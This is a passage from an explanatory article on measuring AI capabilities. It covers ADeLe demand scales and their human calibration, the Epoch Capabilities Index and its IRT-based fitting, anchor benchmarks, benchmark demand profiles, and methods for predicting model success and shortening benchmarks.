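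| Scale or group of scales | Base B | Fall in success over two levels (100-fold expected) | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | about 1,000-fold | −0.55 |
| Attention and scan | 17.19 | about 300-fold | 0.15 |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 45-fold | 0.50 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 26-fold | 0.80 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.17 | 10-fold | 0.27 |
| Atypicality | 2.99 | 9-fold | 2.55 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 3-fold | 0.97 |
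| Comprehension | 1.60 | 2.6-fold | 1.02 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1.6-fold | 1.95 |

For mind modelling and social cognition, the estimated success rate rose with the demand level, probably because there were too few items at levels 3 and 4. Romero and colleagues consider the scales with bases between 3 and 10 well calibrated. That is generous, because with a base of 5.08, success on knowledge items falls 666-fold over four levels, whereas the tenfold rule predicts a 10,000-fold drop.

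### What unequal bases mean for ability profiles

Unequal bases do not by themselves prevent ratios within a scale. Correcting a base multiplies every level on that scale by the same number, like converting metres to feet, so level 4 remains twice level 2. But unequal bases do distort comparisons between scales. According to the fitted lines, about 3% of people would solve an item at level 5 for comprehension, and only about 0.7% would solve one at level 2 for attention. A system with abilities of 5 in comprehension and 2 in attention is therefore more exceptional in attention by the human standard, even though its comprehension score is much higher.

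The intercepts count against a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on measuring difficulty in bits, notes that two ratio measurements of the same thing should be proportional, as kelvin and rankine are, with no offset like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. None of the nine fitted lines goes through zero. Sampling error might explain a small offset, such as 0.15 for attention, but is unlikely to explain all nine. Romero and colleagues compare their choice of the world population to the original definition of the metre, which was also a convention. The comparison works for a scale's unit, which anyone may choose freely, but not for its zero.

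Recalibration could make profiles more comparable. Romero and colleagues report that, after recalibration, current AI systems' knowledge is further ahead, relative to people, than their other abilities. That result is only as reliable as the estimated bases. Researchers without such estimates have to assume that the scales match. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) assumes that one extra level has the same effect in every dimension, because researchers cannot tell from a system's answers whether a scale is steeper or the system is more capable. The level itself may also depend on the rater. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 agreed so poorly about the demands on some capabilities that the researchers excluded those capabilities.

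Unequal scales also affect the ability estimates, because a dominant slice compares levels across scales. An item at level 5 for comprehension and level 4 for attention counts towards the comprehension curve, even though attention is the greater obstacle if the estimated bases are right. Romero and colleagues use the same filter to select the items for their calibration, so their method assumes that levels are comparable across scales, which its results contradict. They could select the items again with the corrected levels, estimate new bases, and repeat until the bases stop changing.

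### Doubts about the extrapolation

The language models seem to predict results much better for some countries than for others. Romero and colleagues divided the TIMSS countries into two clusters. In one, which includes the United States, England and Australia, the models' predictions correlated with the actual results at about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. The researchers see this as a predictable effect of cultural distance that future calibrations can take into account. It is a serious weakness in an estimate for the world population, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

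The models also disagree about what share of the world's population would solve an item. On UK Biobank items, the average gap reported for the world estimates ranges from 18 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 41 for Grok 3. Because there are no true world rates to compare against, these figures presumably show how far each model's estimates differ from the British results. If half the British sample solved an item, a drop of 18 points would put it at level 0.49 and a drop of 41 points at level 1.05, using −log₁₀(p).

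Some differences between the bases may come from the tests. All the ICAR and UK Biobank items are multiple-choice, so guessing raises success rates on hard items and can make a scale look flatter than it is. The two-minute limit in UK Biobank has the opposite effect on items late in the test, because some people never reach them. Each line is also fitted to at most five averages, and the line for atypicality explains only 12% of the variation in its averages.

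The biggest problem is at the upper levels. An error of three percentage points, about the best that any of the models achieved on ICAR, changes the level of an item that half of people can solve by less than 0.03. For an item that 1% can solve, an estimate of 4% would lower the level by 0.6. At level 5, where the tenfold rule implies success rates near 0.01%, errors of that size would hide what the calibration is supposed to measure. Testing experts would be more direct. If one person in 1,000 has the relevant training and 10% of a random sample of those people solve an item, at least one person in 10,000 can solve it.

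## Scales fitted to a population of models

ADeLe measures one system at a time, against demand levels that a rubric has already set. Other ability scales use no rubric. Their designers start from a table of results for many AI models and search for the difficulties and abilities that together best reproduce it. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026.

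### How ECI combines benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind ECI. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter IRT model, with whole benchmarks in place of items and percentage scores in place of right and wrong answers. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

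The slope reflects how much the questions within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they range from very easy to very hard, the score rises slowly as models improve, and the slope is low. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

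Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors of the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Álvarez and Barry (2026) introduced a Bayesian version of the method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, and the index switched to it in November 2026. This version produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one.

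A scale can be fitted despite missing scores because overlapping results link benchmarks that no single model has taken. Suppose all slopes are 1 and benchmark X has a difficulty of 0. Model 1 scores 88% on X, which is a log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. It also scores 50% on benchmark Y, so Y has a difficulty of 2. Model 2 never took X, but it scores 88% on Y, which gives it a capability of 4, and 50% on benchmark Z, which gives Z a difficulty of 4. Z is therefore four units harder than X, although no model has taken both. The formula also predicts that model 1 would score 12% on Z and model 2 would score 98% on X.

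In practice the slopes are unknown too, so a reliable link needs several models. Anthropic's own version of ECI uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the internal and public results overlap so little that Anthropic's scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

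As in any logistic model, one can add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it, without changing any predicted score. The results cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers have to choose them.

Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a difference of 1.05 units.

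The published index uses two AI models as its reference points instead. Epoch AI first makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It chose these numbers for convenience, and its *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 74, and its lead over GPT-5 would look like 48% instead of 16%.

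As on any interval scale, the ratio between two differences in ECI stays the same if the zero or the unit changes. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses differences in ECI to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, so the median lag is about 1.3 times that gap.

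That calculation is valid only if ECI points are the same size everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should "in theory" be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumed logistic curve. Van der Linden's objection to the Rasch model also applies here, because one could stretch part of the scale, reshape the curves to match, and fit the same scores equally well.

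Elo ratings, which come from chess, are another scale of this kind, with opponents in place of benchmarks. The expected result of player A against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R is a player's rating. A lead of 100 points gives an expected result of 64%, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 2,800 and 2,700. The number 400 sets the unit, and the rating organisers give newcomers sets the general level. Ho and colleagues compare their treatment of benchmarks to the way chess websites rate puzzles on the same scale as players.

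### How new models change old scores

Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even when no one has retested it, because each update fits all the models together. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't change the differences between models. For example, if a scale sets the average model at 0 and has three models at −1, 0 and 1, adding a fourth model four units above the middle one moves the original three to −2, −1 and 0.

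Other shifts change the differences between models. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 1, and P has a difficulty of 0. Model A has taken only P and model B only Q, so comparing them depends on model L, which has taken both. L scores 50% on each, so P and Q seem equally difficult. Then a new model, N, scores 88% on P and 73% on Q, a difference of one unit of log-odds. A least-squares fit to the log-odds averages the differences for L and N, which puts Q's difficulty at 0.5. A second new model, N2, scores higher on both benchmarks with the same one-unit difference, which raises Q's difficulty to 0.67. Each increase in Q's difficulty raises B's estimated ability relative to A's by the same amount.

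| Model | Score on P | Score on Q | Ability at first | After adding N | After adding N and N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | – | 62% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| L | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| N | 88% | 73% | – | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| N2 | 95% | 88% | – | – | 2.83 |

B started half a unit behind A, drew level and then overtook it, although neither had answered any more questions. This may be a correction, since L's scores could have been a fluke and two further models give a better estimate of how hard Q is. But if the developers of N and N2 had trained them on leaked answers to P, then P would only look easier than Q, and B would have risen only because of the leak.

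Fixing two AI models' scores at 130 and 150 doesn't stop other models' scores from changing when a benchmark is added. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and their fitted capabilities before rescaling are 0 and 2. A third model with a fitted capability of 3 then scores 160. If GPT-5 does badly on a new benchmark and its fitted capability drops to 1.9, it will still score 150 by definition, but the third model's score will rise to 161.6 even though its fitted capability is still 3.

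### Holding the difficulties fixed

The remedy is to anchor the scale to the benchmarks instead of the models. If P and Q both keep a difficulty of 0 from the first fit, A's ability stays at 1 and B's at 0.5, however many models are added later. N gets an ability of 1.5, halfway between the 2 implied by its score on P and the 1 implied by its score on Q. The disagreement between N's two scores now makes the fit for N poor but doesn't change the older models' abilities. Educational testers have long used common items with fixed difficulties to put the results of different exams on one scale.

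Epoch AI already does something similar for particular subjects. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software engineering indices use each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, and only the models' capabilities are re-estimated, from the benchmarks in that subject. Before the final rescaling, a model's result then depends almost entirely on its own scores, apart from the effect of a small penalty in the fit whose weight depends on the number of models. Epoch could publish a general index in the same way, with difficulties fixed as of some date.

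Scores on a fitted scale move when new models arrive because the scale is refitted, and refitting is optional. If its difficulties are frozen, a fitted scale measures a new system much as ADeLe does. The remaining difference is that the fitted scale derives its difficulties from the results of earlier models, while ADeLe derives them from written descriptions.

Freezing values preserves any mistakes in them. If L's results on P and Q were unusual, B will remain half a unit or more too low for as long as the values stay fixed. New benchmarks are especially risky to freeze. If every model scores about 2% on a benchmark, the log-odds are −3.9, which puts the benchmark 3.9 units above the models if its slope is 1 and 7.8 units above them if its slope is 0.5. It is very hard to distinguish these cases using only the scores. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are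 probably too high for this reason.

### Rasch's argument

Rasch had a stronger reply to the worry about populations. In his model, comparing two items need not depend on who takes them, because the ability of the test-taker cancels. Consider only the cases in which a test-taker solves exactly one of two items. The odds that it was item 1 are

exp(ability − D₁) / exp(ability − D₂) = exp(D₂ − D₁)

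For items with difficulties of 1 and 2, these odds are 2.7 for weak and strong models alike:

| Ability | Solves only item 1 | Solves only item 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.7% | 8.7% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 2.7 |

Strong models provide fewer useful cases because they usually solve both items, but they lead to the same estimate of the gap in difficulty between the items. If AI results followed the Rasch model, adding or removing models would change the precision of this estimate without biasing it.

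ECI does not meet Rasch's conditions, because its benchmarks have different slopes. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 140, which should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, but easier for a model at 150, which should score 72% and 59%. The two-parameter formula keeps part of Rasch's result, since a benchmark's difficulty and slope should come out the same whichever models are tested, apart from the choice of zero and unit. This holds only if the formula describes all the models, which has to be tested.

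*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines how fast AI services are getting cheaper after accounting for improvements in quality. To measure quality, Zhu fits a capability scale to 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten benchmarks with enough results from before and after July 2024 serve as anchors. Zhu fits these first, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating the rest, so that recent benchmarks with few results cannot distort the comparison between older and newer models.

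Zhu then tested whether the anchors work the same way for models released in different years. Nine of the ten had enough data, and six of those failed because models from different years scored differently on them even after an adjustment for overall capability. Either leaked test questions or a real change in what newer models are good at would produce this pattern, and the test cannot separate the two. In either case, the estimated difficulties of those six benchmarks depend on which models are used. Developers also reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks, so the benchmarks that most influence the scale have some of the least independent data.

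### Steady rankings, unsteady distances

Zhu refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors to see how much they matter. The order of the 496 models that could be compared hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order). On this evidence, the rankings such scales produce are not volatile.

The distances between models changed much more than their order. The near-perfect rank correlation doesn't show this, because it reflects only order. In Zhu's data, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much with all ten anchors and about 1.6 times as much without the six. As a result, the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices went from 59% a year to 32%.

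Those figures treat each model's estimated capability as exact. The method Zhu had chosen in advance allows for error in the estimates. Under that method, the annual fall went from 40% to 29%, and the data are also compatible with no change. Zhu's own audit picked out the six anchors, so the comparison shows how sensitive the scale is to them but cannot confirm that they are faulty. Still, anyone who uses ECI points as distances, as Gringras and Salahshoor do, needs the spacing to be right, and a stable ranking does not guarantee that.

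Scores near the ceiling are another weak point. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI replaces anything above 99.9% with 99.9%, a log-odds of 6.9, before fitting. A limit of 99% would give 4.6, and on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the difference is 11 ECI points. The effect on a model with many other results should be much smaller, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice matters. Epoch also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model, so a system that scored above 90% on nearly everything would have no ECI until someone tested it on harder benchmarks.

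For now, such scales measure the strongest models most precisely. Zhu found a median standard error of 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, in units where GPQA Diamond has a slope of 1. Zhu had expected saturation to make the estimates for the strongest models the least certain. Developers and leaderboards run the leading models on many more benchmarks, including new ones, than they do other models.

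### Whether one number is enough

ECI assumes that a single capability explains a model's results on every benchmark. If that were exactly true, all benchmarks would rank models in the same order, apart from chance differences. Zhu compared the rankings on each pair of anchors and found a median correlation of 0.809, so the benchmarks have a lot in common, but not everything. The weakest agreement was between GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and older knowledge tests, which suggests that arithmetic is partly a separate skill.

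Zhu's scale also agrees with ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.930 across 504 models. The two were likely to agree because Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch's database and fitted them with a similar formula. Zhu remarks that almost any competent measure would pass this check. For a harder check, Zhu used answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, estimated abilities from each benchmark separately, and compared them with the overall scale. The median correlation was 0.728, but on chess puzzles it was only 0.098, so a model's general capability was almost no help in predicting how well it solved them.

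Ho and colleagues checked how closely their formula reproduces actual scores. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. The formula had been fitted to the same scores, so these figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be for new results. Another check is that the capabilities of the leading models rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, although the fit did not use release dates.

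The formula's errors often went in the same direction for all of a developer's models. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham of Epoch, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation. The first was close to ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

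Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' scores on domain-specific indices with their scores on a general index. It finds that most generations score higher in software and lower in mathematics, though the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores. Such comparisons show whether a model is unusually good at a subject relative to other models, but not whether AI is advancing faster in mathematics than in programming, because Epoch scales every index to rise at the same overall pace.

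A single score describes highly specialized models worst. Epoch AI acknowledges that such a model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Suppose a model scores 95% on a mathematics benchmark and 10% on each of two others, and all three have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The least-squares method gives the model a capability of −0.48, which predicts a score of 38% on every benchmark. That is 57 points too low in mathematics and 28 points too high on the other two. ADeLe would at least record the strength and the weaknesses on different scales.

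The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each skill counts. If the mathematics benchmark were split into two equally difficult halves, the specialist would have scores of 95%, 95%, 10% and 10%, and its capability would rise from −0.48 to 0.10 with the same answers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable, and they suggest fitting the scale to individual questions where such data exist. That would stop an arbitrary split from giving mathematics more weight, but a collection with twice as many mathematics questions would still favor models that are good at mathematics.

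## Comparing results from different benchmarks

A score of 70% on one benchmark may reflect less ability than a score of 50% on another. In the logistic model with a steepness of 1, a system that scores 70% on a benchmark whose items are all equally difficult has an ability 0.85 log-odds units above that difficulty. A system that scores 50% on such a benchmark has an ability equal to the difficulty of its items. If the second benchmark is more than 0.85 units harder than the first, the system with the lower score is more able.

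This comparison requires that the difficulties of both sets of items be on the same scale and that the items test the same ability. Success must also fall at the same rate on both benchmarks as items get harder, and guessing must help equally. If a system picks at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% means that it knew 60% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. On open-ended questions, its score is about the same as the percentage of answers it knew.

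Researchers can put the item difficulties from two benchmarks on one scale by using results from AI models that have taken both. They can use demand profiles to learn what the items test, which the shared scale doesn't show, and unguessability ratings to learn how much guessing helps. They still have to estimate how quickly a system's success falls as difficulty increases from that system's own results.

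Zhou and colleagues give the example of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, which scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA, and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard parts of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Its abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and conceptualisation are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item is at levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, so the model should usually answer it correctly. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge, so the model's similar scores on these two tests have different causes.

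The profiles explain the size of the drop on the hard part of OlymMATH less well. Most of its reasoning demands are at level 4, where a model with these abilities should succeed more than half the time, but this model solved only 13.3% of the problems. The problems require several kinds of reasoning as well as formal mathematics, and a curve for a single scale doesn't show how these demands combine.

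### What the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe test

Zhou and colleagues compared the demand profile of each benchmark in ADeLe with what its designers say it tests, using two criteria. A benchmark is sensitive to a demand if its items average at least level 2 on that demand's scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if every demand outside its stated purpose averages below level 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

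Six benchmarks were not sensitive to any demand, and nine were sensitive only to demands their designers had not mentioned. The other five (ChemLLMBench, MMLU-Pro, Math, OmniMath and SciBench) were sensitive to some of the intended demands, but never to more than half of them.

| Benchmark | Stated purpose | Demands it is sensitive to | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences, social sciences | 73.5% |
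| LSAT | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading | Everyday knowledge, social sciences | 81.6% |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about events in time | Everyday knowledge | 89.0% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scan | 88.0% |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving | Atypicality | 98.3% |
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Knowledge of applied and natural sciences | 83.7% |
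| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, conceptualisation, attention, identifying relevant information | 34.4% |

The Civil Service Examination is supposed to test logical reasoning, but only the knowledge its questions require varies enough to meet the criterion. That knowledge is in the applied sciences, which include law, so two systems that reason equally well could get different scores because one knows more law.

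TimeQA has a similar problem. Like TempReason and MenatQA, two other benchmarks of reasoning about time, it is sensitive only to everyday knowledge. One ADeLe question of this kind gives a passage listing the posts held by the Estonian politician Siim Kallas and asks which one he held after he was foreign minister. The passage doesn't say when he was foreign minister, so a reader needs outside knowledge to put the posts in order. GPT-4o and the human raters both rated the question level 3 for everyday knowledge, and GPT-4o got it wrong. GPT-4o scored 89.0% on TimeQA and 71.2% on TempReason, but the gap could reflect the knowledge required as easily as the reasoning.

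A benchmark that lacks sensitivity can still be hard. TruthQuest, which consists of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, is one of the six benchmarks that were not sensitive to any demand, yet GPT-4o solved only 43% of it. Because its puzzles cover a narrow range of demand levels, the results can show whether a system can solve that kind of puzzle, but not the level at which its success rate begins to fall.

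The criteria also penalize broad benchmarks. If a third of the items are at level 4 for natural sciences and the rest are at level 0, the average is only 1.33, so the benchmark fails the sensitivity test despite having many difficult science questions. This may partly explain why MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, was sensitive to only one of the five knowledge scales. Low marks for broad benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence of poor design than the results for the Civil Service Examination and TimeQA. A broad benchmark can still be useful if researchers select items by demand level instead of averaging all the results.

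### The dispute about whether language models can reason

Some researchers have cited high benchmark scores as proof that language models can reason, and others have cited low scores as proof that they cannot. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how much models reason and at what levels, rather than whether they can. They produced 20 more demand profiles for benchmarks used in this debate, some of which cover parts of the same benchmark. The table summarises the first twelve.

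| Benchmark | Cited as evidence that models | Usual level of reasoning demands | Other high demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | can reason | About 1 | None |
| GSM8K | can reason | Low | None |
| MATH-500 | can reason | 2 to 3 | Formal mathematics |
| GPQA and its Diamond subset | can reason | About 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
| SuperGPQA | can reason | About 3 | Specialist knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | can reason | 3 to 4 | Volume, atypicality |
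| OlymMATH, easy part | cannot reason | 3, some 4 | Formal mathematics |
| OlymMATH, hard part | cannot reason | 4, a few 5 | Formal mathematics |
| RIMO, numerical and proof parts | cannot reason | About 4 | Volume, atypicality |
| USAMO 2025 | cannot reason | 4 to 5 | Formal mathematics, volume, atypicality |

The early positive claims were based on easy items. SVAMP and GSM8K, both from 2021, consist of school arithmetic problems. The negative claims in the table are based on olympiad-style problems published in 2025. A system with a reasoning ability of about 3 could do very well on the first group and badly on the second, so the results don't contradict each other.

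A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily require more reasoning. The Diamond subset of GPQA is harder than the full set, but its reasoning demands are slightly lower and its knowledge demands are higher. GPQA's designers wanted expert-level questions that people could not easily answer with a web search. It was mostly later users who treated it as a test of reasoning.

RIMO, a set of olympiad problems, shows how a change of format can affect a comparison. One part asks for numerical answers. The other asks for proofs, which a language model marks, stopping at the first mistake. The RIMO paper attributes the lower scores on proofs to weaker mathematical reasoning. However, both parts demand similar reasoning, while the proofs require much more written expression and are marked more strictly.

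Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. It tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and found that even reasoning models failed once the puzzles were large enough. The puzzles' reasoning demands stay around levels 2 to 4, but their volume varies widely. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves with 7 discs and at least 1,023 with 10. A system that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the 7-disc puzzle without error 88% of the time, but the 10-disc puzzle only 36% of the time.

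The explanation is plausible, but it depends on where the rubrics draw the line between reasoning and volume. Keeping a long plan consistent is arguably part of reasoning. A controlled test would vary the reasoning required while keeping the length and other demands fixed. Zhou and colleagues found only a few items in ADeLe suitable for such a test, because high reasoning demands usually come with other high demands.

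The last four profiles come from OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that includes both familiar and unfamiliar types. On one group of problems, models do worse on the unfamiliar types, and the profiles differ mainly in atypicality. As with the other benchmarks, the researchers already knew the scores when they used the profiles to explain them, which is a weaker test than predicting results in advance.

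### Predicting success on unseen items

If a demand level means the same thing on every benchmark, a model's successes and failures on some benchmarks should help predict its results on others. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three kinds of assessor, trained separately for each of the 15 language models. The first is the random forest based on demand levels and unguessability. The second is also a random forest, but it uses the average of the numerical representations of the words in the question. The third is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict success from the question's full text.

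The researchers used two measures of accuracy. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that an assessor ranks a random success above a random failure. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. To calculate it, the researchers divided the predictions into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and averaged the gaps across bands, giving more weight to bands with more items. If an assessor predicts an 80% chance of success for a group of items and the model solves 70% of them, the gap is 0.10.

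An assessor needs both low calibration error and high AUROC. One that always predicts a model's average score would have almost no calibration error on similar items, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would give easy and hard items the same prediction.

On items from the same tasks as the training data, the demand-based assessor had an average AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. The average gives more weight to models with higher overall scores. The trained Llama model had about the same AUROC but a calibration error of 0.04, and it took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand-based assessor took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, not counting the time to rate the items.

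For a harder test, the researchers removed whole tasks from the training data and predicted success on those tasks. The AUROC fell to 0.81 for demand levels, 0.79 for the trained Llama model and 0.74 for word representations. When they removed whole benchmarks, the AUROC for demand levels fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two assessors lost considerably more accuracy. Demand levels therefore predict success on new benchmarks better than the wording of the questions does.

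The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, which give similar averages to GPT-4o's, the supplement reports these figures:

| Language model | Similar items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
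| o1 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that results are weaker on new benchmarks because ADeLe has few items hard enough to challenge the strongest models, and because some benchmarks have combinations of demands that rarely occur elsewhere. When the researchers remove ChemLLMBench, for example, the assessor has few similar items to learn from. More varied items might therefore improve the predictions. The results for o1 are still a concern because people are likely to want predictions most for new tasks and the strongest models.

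### Other ways to describe an item

The supplement compares the demand scales with simpler descriptions of the same items. One is GPT-4o's single difficulty rating. Another is Bloom's taxonomy, an educational classification that runs from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. A third, by Miller and Tang, sorts work into six types, such as summarising and reviewing. The table gives the AUROC of a random forest with each description. (The captions for the new-task and new-benchmark results of the rival descriptions seem to have changed places in the supplement, so the table assigns them by the ADeLe figures quoted beside them.)

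| Description of the item | Similar items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader categories | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Five demands and unguessability | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's types and difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
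| Difficulty alone | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy alone | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang's types alone | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

The full set of demands did best in every column, but its lead over the single difficulty rating shrank from 0.11 on similar items to 0.05 on new benchmarks. Much of the extra detail apparently helps only when the assessor has already seen similar tasks.

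Most of the 18 scales also add little to predictions about new benchmarks. An assessor with only five of them and unguessability did almost as well as the full version. The five are calibrating knowns and unknowns, formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. For o1, the smaller version had an AUROC of 0.74 on new benchmarks. Two versions with all 19 inputs, one using DeepSeek-V3's ratings and the other combining data from all 15 models, had about 0.67, no better than the single difficulty rating. With the extra inputs, the assessors may have learned patterns specific to the training benchmarks.

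Few items in ADeLe require much social or spatial reasoning, so the scales for those abilities could hardly improve the average. They might matter more on a benchmark that tests those abilities, and they can still help explain why a model failed a particular item.

### Using the scales to shorten benchmarks

In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and two colleagues (2025), none of whom had worked on ADeLe, used the demand scales to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of items. GPT-4o rated every item on 16 of the scales. The researchers then grouped items with similar ratings, tested the model on one item from each group and gave more weight to items from larger groups. They combined the resulting estimate with another from logistic curves fitted to the model's answers.

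The usual methods choose items based on how hundreds of earlier models answered them. Rating an item on 16 scales takes 16 calls to a language model, compared with about 300 for the IRT method in the study. Rating also works on new benchmarks that no model has taken. The researchers tested their method on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks and 28,659 items. The table shows the average error in percentage points for 95 models.

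| Share of items used | Random choice | Best method based on earlier models | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The demand ratings clearly helped with the smallest sample of about 71 items, but random selection did just as well with larger samples. Results on the six individual benchmarks were mixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, with six recent models, the method reduced the error from 5.3 to 3.5 points with 1% of the items, but only from 3.2 to 2.9 points with 2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gain with the 1% sample is encouraging because GPT-4o was rating questions mostly too hard for it to answer.

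The study supports using the scales to find similar items. It provides little evidence that results from different benchmarks are comparable, because Bean and colleagues always estimated a benchmark's score from its own items.

### Prediction and a common unit

Good predictions on new benchmarks suggest that a given level on a scale means roughly the same thing on different benchmarks. If level 3 in logical reasoning were much harder on one benchmark than on the others, an assessor trained on the others would overestimate success there. The low calibration error on new benchmarks is therefore better evidence for comparability than the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. However, an overestimate on one benchmark can cancel out an underestimate on another if the predicted probabilities fall in the same band, so calibration figures for each benchmark would be more convincing.

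These predictions don't show that different scales share a unit. The random forest sets its own thresholds for each scale, so it would predict just as well if level 3 in logic were equivalent to level 5 in history.

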